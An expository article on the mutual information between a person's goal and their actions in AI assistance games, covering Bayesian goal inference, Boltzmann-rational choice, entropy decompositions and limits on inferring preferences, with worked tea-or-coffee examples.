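# Mutual Information Between a Human's Goal and Their Actions, and How It Is Bounded

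## A hidden goal, a window of actions and an observer

The mutual information between a person's goal and their actions is the average amount that an observer learns about the goal by watching the person act. Researchers who study AI assistants use this quantity from information theory because an assistant often has to help somebody whose goal it does not know. Mutual information is zero when the person would act the same way whatever their goal, and highest when every goal calls for a different action, so that a single action reveals the goal. Real behaviour usually falls between these extremes.

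An upper bound on this mutual information limits how much an assistant can learn about the person's goal from watching alone. Such a bound is useful when the exact value is hard to compute, and it can also be a step in a larger proof. For example, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses one to connect a person's influence over the future with the reward they end up getting.

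### The assistance setting

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) describes a person and a robot who cook together from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, but the robot doesn't know which and the person cannot tell it. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal the person wants and 0 otherwise. The robot sees the state of the kitchen and every ingredient the person adds.

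This way of posing the problem grew out of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, meaning the rule that scores outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a given reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), found that the same observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions, and they proposed heuristics for picking one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept all the candidates and put a probability on each, so that an expert's actions became evidence that shifts the probabilities. This made the goal a random variable, which it has to be for its mutual information with the actions to be defined.

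Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then made the observer a partner in a game, which later authors call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot receive the same reward, and both know the starting probabilities of the candidate reward functions, but only the human knows which one is real. They proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about the goal. The robot can therefore discard its past observations as long as it keeps that belief up to date.

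*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this setup. The human observes a preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action but not the preference before it responds. The human may have a new preference in each round, but it is simpler and more common to assume that the goal stays fixed while the assistant watches.

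The *goal*, written $R$ for reward function, is whatever the person is trying to achieve. The literature uses the two terms interchangeably. The person knows $R$, while the assistant treats it as a random variable. The assistant's *prior* is its probability distribution over the candidate goals before it has watched any action. As *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* explains, such a distribution can represent uncertainty about one person's objective, a range of skills that one person may try to carry out, or a population of people who want different things. The calculations are the same in each case. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the prior belongs to whoever is inferring the goal, and that every amount of information about the goal is relative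 to that prior. Two observers with different priors can therefore learn different amounts from the same actions.

A *policy* gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s, r)$ that the person takes each available action $a$, for every situation $s$ and goal $r$. The definition doesn't require the person to choose well. The *window* is the $K+1$ consecutive human actions, from time $t$ to time $t+K$, whose informativeness is being assessed. With $K = 0$ the window is a single action. The *history*, $h$, is everything the assistant saw before the window's first action, including the person's situation at time $t$.

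When an action arrives, the assistant revises its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have taken that action, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(r \mid a, h) = \frac{P(r \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid s, r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid s, r')}$$

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, built assistants based on this update. One opened doors for a player in a computer game, and another offered shortcuts to the folder a user seemed to be looking for. The assistants do not change their belief about the goal when an observation contains no action by the user, because in their model the assistant's actions cannot change the goal.

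The kitchen example illustrates the rule. Suppose the person ignores the robot's need to learn. In the version that Malik and colleagues analyse, she may then start with any of the three ingredients if she wants soup, or with bread or meat if she wants a sandwich, and she picks at random among the allowed ingredients. The robot initially assigns each meal a probability of 0.5, then sees her add bread. Someone making a sandwich does that half the time and someone making soup a third of the time, so the probability of a sandwich rises to 0.6. If she had added tomatoes, the probability of soup would have risen to 1.

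An action changes the observer's belief only if some goals make it more likely than others; otherwise the likelihood factor cancels in the update. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a block-building task in which the robot does not know which of two shapes the person wants. Both shapes begin with a single block on the table, so the robot learns nothing about the goal from the first block. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) notes that some states reveal much more than others, namely those in which different goals call for different actions.

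### A noisily rational person

To apply Bayes' rule the assistant needs a policy for the person, and that means a model of how people choose. Perfect optimality is a bad model, if only because a single slip would then rule out the true goal for good. The usual replacement is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_r(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_r(s,a'))}$$

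The action's value, $Q_r(s,a)$, is the total reward that a person with goal $r$ can expect from taking it now and acting sensibly afterwards. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ controls how strongly the person favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses uniformly at random. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the person takes only the best action, or chooses evenly among the best if several tie. Ramachandran and Amir used the same form and interpreted $\beta$ as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

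Only differences in value between actions matter in the formula, because a constant added to every action's value cancels. $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

Even when $\beta$ is very large, an action can leave the goal uncertain. At one stage of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block task, one of the shapes has a single best next move, which is to place a block to the side. For the other shape, placing a block to the side and placing one on top are equally good, so a perfectly rational builder would place it to the side half the time. If a robot starts at even odds and sees a block placed to the side, its belief in the first shape can rise to at most 2/3, however rational it takes the person to be. If its initial belief in the first shape is below 1/3, the same move cannot raise that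 belief past 1/2.

The smallest case with any uncertainty in it has two goals and two actions. A person wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and reaches for either the tea tin or the coffee tin. The matching tin is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. At $\beta = 1$ she picks the matching tin with probability

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} = \frac{2.718}{3.718} = 0.731$$

and the wrong tin with probability 0.269. This is a rather absent-minded person, who gets it wrong more than a quarter of the time. Multiplying by the prior of one half gives the probability of each combination:

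| | Reaches for tea | Reaches for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| Wants coffee | 0.134 | 0.366 |

Now the assistant sees her reach for the tea tin. Only the left-hand column is still possible, and it sums to 0.5, so the probability that she wants tea is 0.366 / 0.5 = 0.731. (The posterior equals the chance of a match only because the prior is even and the two goals mirror each other.)

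Suppose she reaches again, and her second choice depends on her goal but not on her first choice. Ramachandran and Amir make a similar assumption, that the expert's policy stays the same over time, which lets them multiply the likelihoods of successive actions. If she reaches for the tea tin again, the assistant's belief rises from 0.731 to 0.881. If she reaches for the coffee tin, it returns to its starting value of 0.5.

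### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The belief that comes out of Bayes' rule depends on what the person happened to do. To say how much there is to learn in general, one averages over what she might do, and for that one needs a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is *entropy*:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log p(x)$$

Entropy measures uncertainty about a random variable $X$. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log(1/p)$, which is large for rare outcomes and zero for certain ones, and entropy is the average surprise. It is zero when one value is certain and largest when all values are equally likely. The logarithm makes independent uncertainties add, so two coin flips are twice as uncertain as one, although they have four possible outcomes.

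The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives *bits*, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The natural logarithm gives *nats*, which are convenient when formulas contain exponentials, as in the Boltzmann policy. One bit is 0.693 nats, and one nat is 1.443 bits. Before the person moves, the choice between tea and coffee has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among $N$ equally likely goals has $\log_2 N$ bits.

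Fern and colleagues proved that the entropy of the goal distribution limits how often a simplified assistant offers the wrong help. Before each step, the assistant offers help with the action it estimates is most likely to suit the user, who accepts whenever the help fits the goal. Each rejected offer at least halves the total prior probability of the goals that are still possible, so the expected number of rejected offers in a task is at most the entropy in bits. For a user looking for one of 1,024 equally likely folders, the limit is ten rejected offers.

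*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once the observer has seen $Y$:

$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log p(x \mid y)$$

After one reach, the assistant's belief is 0.731 against 0.269, which has an entropy of 0.840 bits. This is the same whichever tin the person chose, so the conditional entropy of the goal given one action is also 0.840 bits. Conditional entropy is an average over observations, and a particular observation can leave the observer less certain than before. For example, if the person reaches for the tea tin and then for the coffee tin, the second reach raises the uncertainty from 0.840 bits back to 1 bit. On average, though, seeing $Y$ never increases the uncertainty about $X$.

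The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ measures how far $p$ lies from $q$. It can be read as the average extra surprise of someone who expects $q$ when the outcomes follow $p$. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, if Fern and colleagues' assistant works from a mistaken prior, their bound on the expected number of rejected offers rises from the entropy of the true goal distribution to that entropy plus the KL divergence of the true distribution from the mistaken one.

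*Mutual information* is the average drop in uncertainty about $X$ that comes from seeing $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The expression on the right is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so the actions are as informative about the goal as the goal is about the actions. This means we can also compute it as the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains once the goal is known, and most of the bounds start from this form.

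In the tea and coffee example, the uncertainty about the goal is 1 bit before the action and 0.840 bits after it, so one action carries 0.160 bits, or 0.111 nats. The log-ratio form gives the same number. With probability 0.731, the person reaches for the right tin, and the probability that the assistant gives to her true goal rises from 0.5 to 0.731, a gain of 0.548 bits. With probability 0.269, she reaches for the wrong tin, and the probability of her true goal falls from 0.5 to 0.269, a loss of 0.895 bits. The loss is larger than the gain but happens less often, and the average is a gain of 0.160 bits.

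Malik and colleagues also worked out what the person in the kitchen does when she takes the robot's ignorance of her goal into account. If she wants soup, she starts with tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. This would be a waste if she were cooking alone, but a robot that expects such signals can infer from it that she wants a sandwich. Her first move then carries the full 1 bit, compared with 0.191 bits when she picks at random among the allowed ingredients. The recipes and the prior are the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from her policy.

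*Goal information* is this quantity for a window of actions, given the history before it:

$$I(R;\, A_t, \dots, A_{t+K} \mid h)$$

The definition includes the history because an assistant that has already learned something about the goal has less left to learn. Suppose the assistant has seen the tea-or-coffee person reach once, and the window covers only her second reach. The goal information in that window is 0.127 bits, compared with 0.160 bits for the first reach. A window covering both reaches contains 0.287 bits, the sum of the two. This is less than twice 0.160 because the second reach partly repeats the information from the first.

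Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define *goal revelation*, which is closely related to goal information. Both are the entropy of the prior minus the uncertainty that remains after a window of fixed length, during which the goal does not change. For goal revelation, the observer watches the sequence of world states, whereas goal information is based on the person's actions. The simplest upper bound on both quantities is the entropy of the prior, which is $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ equally likely goals and therefore 1 bit for tea and coffee.

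## What the quantity measures and what it does not

Written out in full, the goal information in a window of actions is

$$I(R; A_t,\dots,A_{t+K}\mid h)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid h)\sum_{\mathbf a}P(\mathbf a\mid r,h)\,\log\frac{P(\mathbf a\mid r,h)}{P(\mathbf a\mid h)}$$

where $\mathbf a$ stands for one possible run of $K+1$ actions. The fraction compares how probable that run is for a person with goal $r$ with how probable it is for an observer who does not know the goal.

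The weights $P(r \mid h)$ are the observer's belief about the goal at the start of the window. The probabilities $P(\mathbf a \mid r,h)$ come from the person's policy, and for a single action they are $\pi(a \mid s,r)$. In a longer window, the person's second action depends on her new situation, which depends on how the world and the assistant responded to her first action. Two assistants can therefore get different amounts of information about the same person's goal.

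*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* models the human as Boltzmann-rational. The value she puts on an action already accounts for what the robot will do, so the robot affects her choices from the first action. The history contains every state up to and including time $t$ and every human action before $t$, but not the robot's actions. Because the robot chooses without access to $R$, its past actions add no information about the goal once an observer has the states and the human's actions.

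The paper also averages over histories, where the formula above fixes one:

$$I(R; A_t,\dots,A_{t+K}\mid H)=\sum_h P(h)\; I(R; A_t,\dots,A_{t+K}\mid h)$$

The average can hide large differences between cases. In the kitchen example, a person who starts with tomatoes has already shown that she wants soup, so any later window of actions contains 0 bits of information about her goal. If she starts with bread instead, there is still something to learn about her goal.

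Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, use the one-action version to train artificial agents. The agents maximise expected reward plus a weight times $I(A; G \mid S)$, where $G$ is the agent's goal, $A$ its action and $S$ the current state. Agents trained with a positive weight signal their goals, and agents trained with a negative weight hide them. Conditioning on the current state is the same as conditioning on the history only if the state records everything that happened before.

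### Actions and their consequences

Goal revelation, the quantity that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study, replaces the actions with the sequence of world states. The goal affects the world only through what the person does, and the states often carry less information about the goal than the actions do. In one of the paper's constructions, a person wants to enter a particular one of four rooms and always tries that room's door. If the robot keeps all four doors shut, she stays where she is whatever her goal, so the states reveal 0 bits. An observer who can see which door she tries learns the full 2 bits from her first attempt.

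But the states can also carry more than the actions. Suppose a waiter flips a coin and offers a customer either tea or coffee. She nods if the offer matches what she wants and shakes her head if it doesn't, and the waiter then brings the drink she wants. The states (the offer and the drink) reveal her goal completely. Her actions alone reveal nothing, because she is as likely to nod when she wants tea as when she wants coffee. (This adapts a counterexample by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues in which the person reports whether a random state matches her goal.)

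The measured information depends on where the window starts. If the waiter makes the offer before the window opens, the offer is part of $h$ and the nod carries 1 bit. If he makes it between two actions inside the window, the formula leaves out the offer and the window contains 0 bits. An assistant in the room would hear the offer either way, so an upper bound on the goal information in a long window is not necessarily an upper bound on what an assistant can learn if it also sees the states between actions. A single action doesn't have this problem, because $h$ already includes the situation in which the person acts, and whatever happens next depends on the goal only through the action.

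### An average over goals

Goal information is zero exactly when the person's actions have the same probabilities under every goal that the observer considers possible. This doesn't require her to act at random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate a driver who prefers either a high speed or a low one. In one of their traffic scenes, a fully rational driver behaves the same way under both preferences, so an observer learns nothing about which one she has. The observer can learn something from a short-sighted driver, who merges and stays in lane if she prefers a low speed but starts to pass on the right if she prefers a high one.

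The quantity also does not describe a single episode. Suppose a person always takes the tea tin when she wants tea and the coffee tin when she wants coffee. This morning she wanted tea and took the tea tin. Her action carries 1 bit only because she would have taken the other tin if she had wanted coffee, which a recording of this morning would not show. Calculating goal information therefore requires knowing, or assuming, what the person would do under goals she does not have.

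Mutual information is an average, so a single action can provide much more or much less information about the goal. In the kitchen example, when the person picks at random among the allowed ingredients, her first move provides 0.191 bits on average. One time in six she adds tomatoes, which reduces the robot's uncertainty about her goal by the full 1 bit. The other five times she adds bread or meat, which reduces it by only 0.029 bits.

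### The prior and the list of goals

An observer who thinks the tea-or-coffee person is equally likely to want either drink gets 0.160 bits from one reach when $\beta = 1$. A colleague who has known her for years, and puts the probability that she wants tea at 0.9, gets 0.059 bits from the same reach. He learns less because he started with only 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and one absent-minded reach does little to change his strong belief.

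The mutual information also depends on the list of candidate goals. Suppose that the person never takes the wrong tin, and that the observer divides "tea" into "tea with milk" and "tea without", giving three equally likely goals. The prior uncertainty rises from 1 bit to 1.585 bits, but the information her choice of tin can give falls from 1 bit to 0.918 bits, because two of the three goals now lead to the tea tin and the observer already expects her to choose it. If she wants cocoa and cocoa isn't on the list, an observer using Bayes' rule will assign all the probability to goals she does not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not consider goals outside the list, but they note that a different list gives different numbers.

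Mutual information can be calculated exactly under a convenient prior. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study the reverse case, how much an optimal policy reveals about the world to an observer who knows the goal but not how the world works. They assume a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities in a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal then gives exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about the world, or 10 bits for ten states and two actions. The result is this simple because the prior is symmetric, so each of the $m^n$ policies is optimal in an equally large share of the possible worlds. Lists of human goals rarely have such a symmetry, and many goals may call for the same behaviour.

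### Aliasing and ambiguity

If an observer considers a hundred goals equally likely, their uncertainty about a person's goal is 6.64 bits. Suppose the person acts in only two ways, with fifty of the goals leading to each. Even an observer who sees her behaviour perfectly then learns only which group of fifty contains her goal, which is 1 bit, and 5.64 bits of uncertainty remain. One bit is the most that two behaviours can reveal on average. If 99 of the goals led to one behaviour and a single goal to the other, the observer would learn at most 0.081 bits on average.

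Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turn this into an exact decomposition. They put two goals in the same *behaviour class*, $Z$, if the person would act identically under both in every situation that can actually come up during the window. Differences that would show only in situations she can't reach do not count. The goal affects the trajectory only through the class, so the trajectory carries exactly as much information about the goal as about the class. The uncertainty that remains about the goal $G$ after the observer has seen the trajectory $\xi$, starting from state $s$, then splits in two:

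$$H(G\mid \xi,s)=\underbrace{H(G\mid Z,s)}_{\text{goal-policy aliasing}}+\underbrace{H(Z\mid \xi,s)}_{\text{policy-trajectory ambiguity}}$$

*Aliasing* is the uncertainty about the goal that would remain if the observer knew exactly how the person was behaving. It arises because several goals lead to the same behaviour. *Ambiguity* is the uncertainty about the behaviour, which arises because different behaviours can produce the same trajectory. Goal revelation is therefore at most $H(Z \mid s)$, the entropy of the behaviours, which can be far below the entropy of the goals.

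The same argument works if the observer watches actions instead of states. Take four equally likely goals: tea or coffee, each with or without milk. The person reaches for a tin at $\beta = 1$, and whether she wants milk has no effect on that. The 2 bits of prior uncertainty then divide as follows:

| Part of the uncertainty | Bits |
|---|---|
| What the reach reveals | 0.160 |
| Ambiguity: did she mean to take the other tin? | 0.840 |
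| Aliasing: does she want milk? | 1.000 |

An assistant would have to handle ambiguity and aliasing differently. If it repeatedly watched her reach for a tin, the ambiguity would fall towards zero, but the assistant would learn nothing about milk. To learn about milk, it needs a window long enough to include a moment when milk matters, such as when she does or doesn't open the fridge. The goals then fall into four behaviour classes instead of two.

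The amount of ambiguity also depends on what the observer can see. In the example with the four shut doors, the person behaves differently for each goal, so there is no aliasing. But an observer who sees only the states still has 2 bits of ambiguity, while one who also sees which door she tries has none.

### Information without attainment

High goal information does not mean that the person gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an interface that serves two equally likely goals. It delivers the intended outcome with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An example is a drinks machine with a tea button and a coffee button that breaks down one time in ten. A drink gives 1 bit of information about the goal and a breakdown gives none, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

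If the wires are swapped, the tea button produces coffee and the coffee button produces tea. Suppose the person keeps pressing the button for the drink she wants. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal whenever a drink appears, because coffee now means that she wanted tea. Goal revelation is therefore still 0.9 bits, but attainment has fallen from 0.9 to 0.

Mutual information is the entropy of the outcome minus the average entropy of the outcome given the goal. A swap changes which goal goes with which distribution over outcomes, but does not change the collection of distributions. If the goals are equally likely, both terms stay the same, and so does the mutual information. This holds for any number of goals and any reshuffling of their outcomes. If the reshuffling gives every goal the outcome that belonged to a different one, and pursuing one goal never attained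 another before the reshuffling, then no goal is ever attained. Therefore, no formula that takes only goal revelation as input can guarantee that the person attains anything.

The number of bits also depends on how the machine fails. If its errors produced the wrong drink instead of a breakdown, the drink would reveal only 0.531 bits about her goal, though she would still get what she wanted 90% of the time. Swapping the drinks would then leave the information at 0.531 bits, but she would get what she wanted only 10% of the time.

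The goal information in her actions depends even less on whether she gets what she wants. If she always presses the button for the drink she wants, her first press carries 1 bit, whether the machine works, has crossed wires or has no power. A real customer who got coffee twice after pressing the tea button would try the other button, but the theorem assumes that she doesn't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) with an earlier version of this observation, that shuffling the key bindings of an assistive interface doesn't change the information from the user's commands to the next state. To address this, Reddy and colleagues assume that users give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, and add a term to the objective that makes use of that noise.

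### The observer's model of the person

With the swapped machine, the observer had to know about the crossed wires to read the outcomes correctly. It has to know the person's policy in the same way, and so far the examples have assumed that it does. Suppose instead that there are two kinds of people. A seeker always takes the tin that matches her goal, and an avoider always takes the other one. (An avoider doesn't have to be perverse. Somebody who wrongly believes that the labels on the tins are the wrong way round will take the wrong tin every time.)

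| | Seeker | Avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | takes the tea tin | takes the coffee tin |
| Wants coffee | takes the coffee tin | takes the tea tin |

An observer knows that a person wants either tea or coffee, and that she is either a seeker, who takes what she wants, or an avoider, who takes the other. The observer considers all four combinations equally likely, and then sees her take the tea tin. She is either a seeker who wants tea or an avoider who wants coffee, and these are still equally likely, so the probability that she wants tea remains 0.5. Her action carries 0 bits about her goal. It would have carried 1 bit if the observer had known which kind of person she was. Her action rules out two of the four combinations, but this tells the observer only how her goal and her kind go together.

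Even odds between seeking and avoiding are an extreme assumption. If the observer thinks she is a seeker with probability $q$, one action carries $1 - h(q)$ bits, where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$. This is 0.531 bits at $q = 0.9$ and 0.160 bits at $q = 0.731$. The second value is the same as for the Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ because, for a single action, that person and a population of 73.1% seekers and 26.9% avoiders produce identical probabilities.

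The two cases differ once the observer sees more than one action. Two reaches by the absent-minded person carry 0.287 bits, and the total approaches 1 bit as the observer sees more reaches, because her slips average out. A seeker or an avoider takes the same tin every time, so further reaches add nothing and the goal information stays at 0.160 bits. Watching for longer can therefore overcome random error, but not a consistent bias whose direction the observer doesn't know.

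An observer that is sure of the wrong model can end up worse off than if it had not watched. Suppose the person is a noisy avoider, who takes the matching tin with probability 0.269, but the observer models her as a noisy seeker with $\beta = 1$. Before she acts, the observer's average surprise on learning her true goal would be 1 bit. After the observer updates on her action, it would be 1.506 bits. With a correct model, it would have fallen to 0.840 bits.

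Chan and colleagues measured this average surprise, which they called *log loss*, in simulations. They simulated people because nobody can directly access a real person's reward function to check the answer against. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. An observer that treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational could do worse than if it had kept its prior.

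The same study found that an observer with the right model can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions each, and gave the observer 64 candidate reward functions. When the observer saw enough behaviour, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. They also prove that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while some irrational behaviour reveals as much as possible. Because they compared the most informative setting of each bias, the experiment shows that biases can make people's goals easier to infer, but not whether real people's biases do.

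Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee either slightly, by 1 unit of reward, or strongly, by 3 units. If she is perfectly rational, she always takes the tea tin, and an observer can't tell how strong her preference is. If she sometimes takes the coffee by mistake, how often she does so is evidence of how strong her preference is. At $\beta = 1$, she takes the tea with probability 0.731 if the preference is slight and 0.953 if it is strong, so one choice gives an observer 0.072 bits of information about which preference she has.

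### Wants and mistakes

The seeker and the avoider are a simple case of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The paper assumes that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The observer must work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

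They begin by proving that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. To rule anything out, the observer needs a prior over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

Without a prior over planners, $P(p)$, this likelihood is undefined, and so is goal information, which depends on the same kind of likelihood. A Boltzmann model with a known $\beta$ amounts to a very strong prior of this kind, since it puts all its probability on a single way of planning.

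Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and merely happens to follow this policy, or that the only thing she wants at each moment is to do what the policy prescribes. Every explanation $(p, R)$ also has a mirror image $(-p, -R)$, in which the person has the opposite goals and plans so as to defeat them. For example, someone who donates to charity may want to help the poor, or may want to harm them but consistently choose actions that help them. Both explanations produce identical behaviour, and describing the mirror image takes little more than adding two minus signs to the original.

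The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the same difficulty in his "easy goal inference problem". The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open. He thinks that making a model predict better, the usual way to improve it, does not help here, because a perfect predictor of human behaviour would only allow an AI to imitate people, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the AI would need to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and he doubts that describing these is any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole.

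Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* and proposes looking for a minimal set to build into the observer. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* develops a similar idea. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating something as a rational agent in order to predict it. The essay contrasts this with a "preference stance", which people take towards each other to find out what the other person wants so that they can satisfy it, rather than to make better predictions.

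The argument about simplicity is also weaker than the theorem about compatibility. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, but they only conjecture, with informal arguments, that any sensible explanation is more complex. If people's behaviour comes from goals and habits of planning, a description in those terms might be the shortest one. Similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't pick out the laws of physics, since one can always "explain" a series of events by listing them. This objection doesn't resolve the choice between $(p,R)$ and its mirror image $(-p,-R)$, though. A strict preference for short programs would favour whichever takes fewer symbols to write, and nothing guarantees that this is the right one.

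Christiano accepts that a simple model of error is good enough for a narrow task like driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company. Chan and colleagues found that the model doesn't have to be exact, since an observer that assumed the right type of bias but only roughly the right strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A reader commenting on Christiano's essay suggests that when a person's preferences remain unclear, the system should protect her ability to act for herself, even if that means satisfying them less well. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* goes further, with a robot that never estimates the person's goal and tries only to increase the influence of her actions on the future.

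## Marginal and conditional entropy

With the history held fixed and left out of the notation, and with $A$ standing for the whole window of actions, goal information is

$$I(R;A)=\sum_{r,a}P(r,a)\,\log\frac{P(a\mid r)}{P(a)}$$

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of two logarithms, so this average splits into two entropies:

$$I(R;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid R)$$

The *marginal entropy* $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the actions when the observer does not know the goal. The *conditional entropy* $H(A\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the observer does know it. Before the tea-or-coffee person reaches for a tin at $\beta=1$, an observer who does not know her goal has 1 bit of uncertainty about which tin she will take. A friend who knows her goal still has 0.840 bits, because she often takes the wrong tin. The difference, 0.160 bits, is the information her choice gives about her goal.

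A second form follows from Bayes' rule, which makes two ratios equal:

$$\frac{P(a\mid r)}{P(a)}=\frac{P(r\mid a)}{P(r)}$$

If an action is 1.5 times as likely from somebody who wants tea as from a person whose goal is unknown, then seeing it makes "she wants tea" 1.5 times as probable. Putting the right-hand ratio into the average gives

$$I(R;A)=H(R)-H(R\mid A)$$

which is the observer's uncertainty about the goal before the actions minus the uncertainty after them. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the same derivation line by line for a machine-learning system that chooses which data to have labelled.

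### When each form is convenient

The form with goal entropies is easier to interpret because the goal is what matters to an assistant. It is also practical when the list of goals is short and the window is long. Twenty choices between two tins have more than a million possible outcomes, but if there are only two goals, the observer's belief after any of those outcomes is a single probability. Averaging the entropy of the final belief over simulated runs then gives an estimate of the conditional entropy.

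The form with action entropies is better when the goals are many or continuous. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to learn about an entire function, whose entropy is poorly defined. Each of their experiments had a yes or no outcome, whose entropy is easy to compute. Using the outcome entropies also took less computation, because they need only the current belief. Comparing possible experiments by the entropy of the function would have required a new posterior for every possible result of every experiment.

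Suppose the person's preference for tea over coffee is a number, equally likely to lie anywhere between −3 (she much prefers coffee) and 3 (she much prefers tea), and that $\beta=1$. There are now infinitely many possible goals, and no finite number of bits could specify hers exactly, but she still chooses between only two tins. She is equally likely to take either, so the marginal entropy is 1 bit. The conditional entropy, averaged over her possible preferences, is 0.674 bits, which leaves 0.326 bits of goal information.

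The form with goal entropies still works here if we use *differential entropy*, the extension of entropy to continuous quantities, but its two terms mean little separately. The preference has a differential entropy of $\log_2 6 = 2.585$ bits. If we measure reward in units ten times larger, the range is only 0.6 wide and the differential entropy becomes −0.737 bits, although the person has not changed. The change of units shifts both terms by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference. *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) gives this as a reason to work with mutual information, which does not depend on how we represent the unknown.

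### What an upper bound needs

Goal information is the marginal entropy minus the conditional entropy, so an upper bound on it needs a ceiling on the marginal entropy and a floor under the conditional entropy. Suppose all we know about the tea-or-coffee person is that she takes the wrong tin between 20% and 50% of the time. Two tins allow at most 1 bit of marginal entropy, and a slip rate in that range means at least 0.722 bits of conditional entropy. Her reach therefore carries at most 0.278 bits of information about her goal. A ceiling on the conditional entropy would help only with a lower bound.

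The slack in the two estimates adds up. If the ceiling is 0.1 bits too high and the floor 0.1 bits too low, the bound is 0.2 bits above the true value, which is more than the total information one reach reveals at $\beta=1$. Zero always works as the floor, since the entropy of a discrete choice is never negative. The bound then depends only on the number of different things the person might do, and it is loose when much of the variety in her behaviour is unrelated to her goal.

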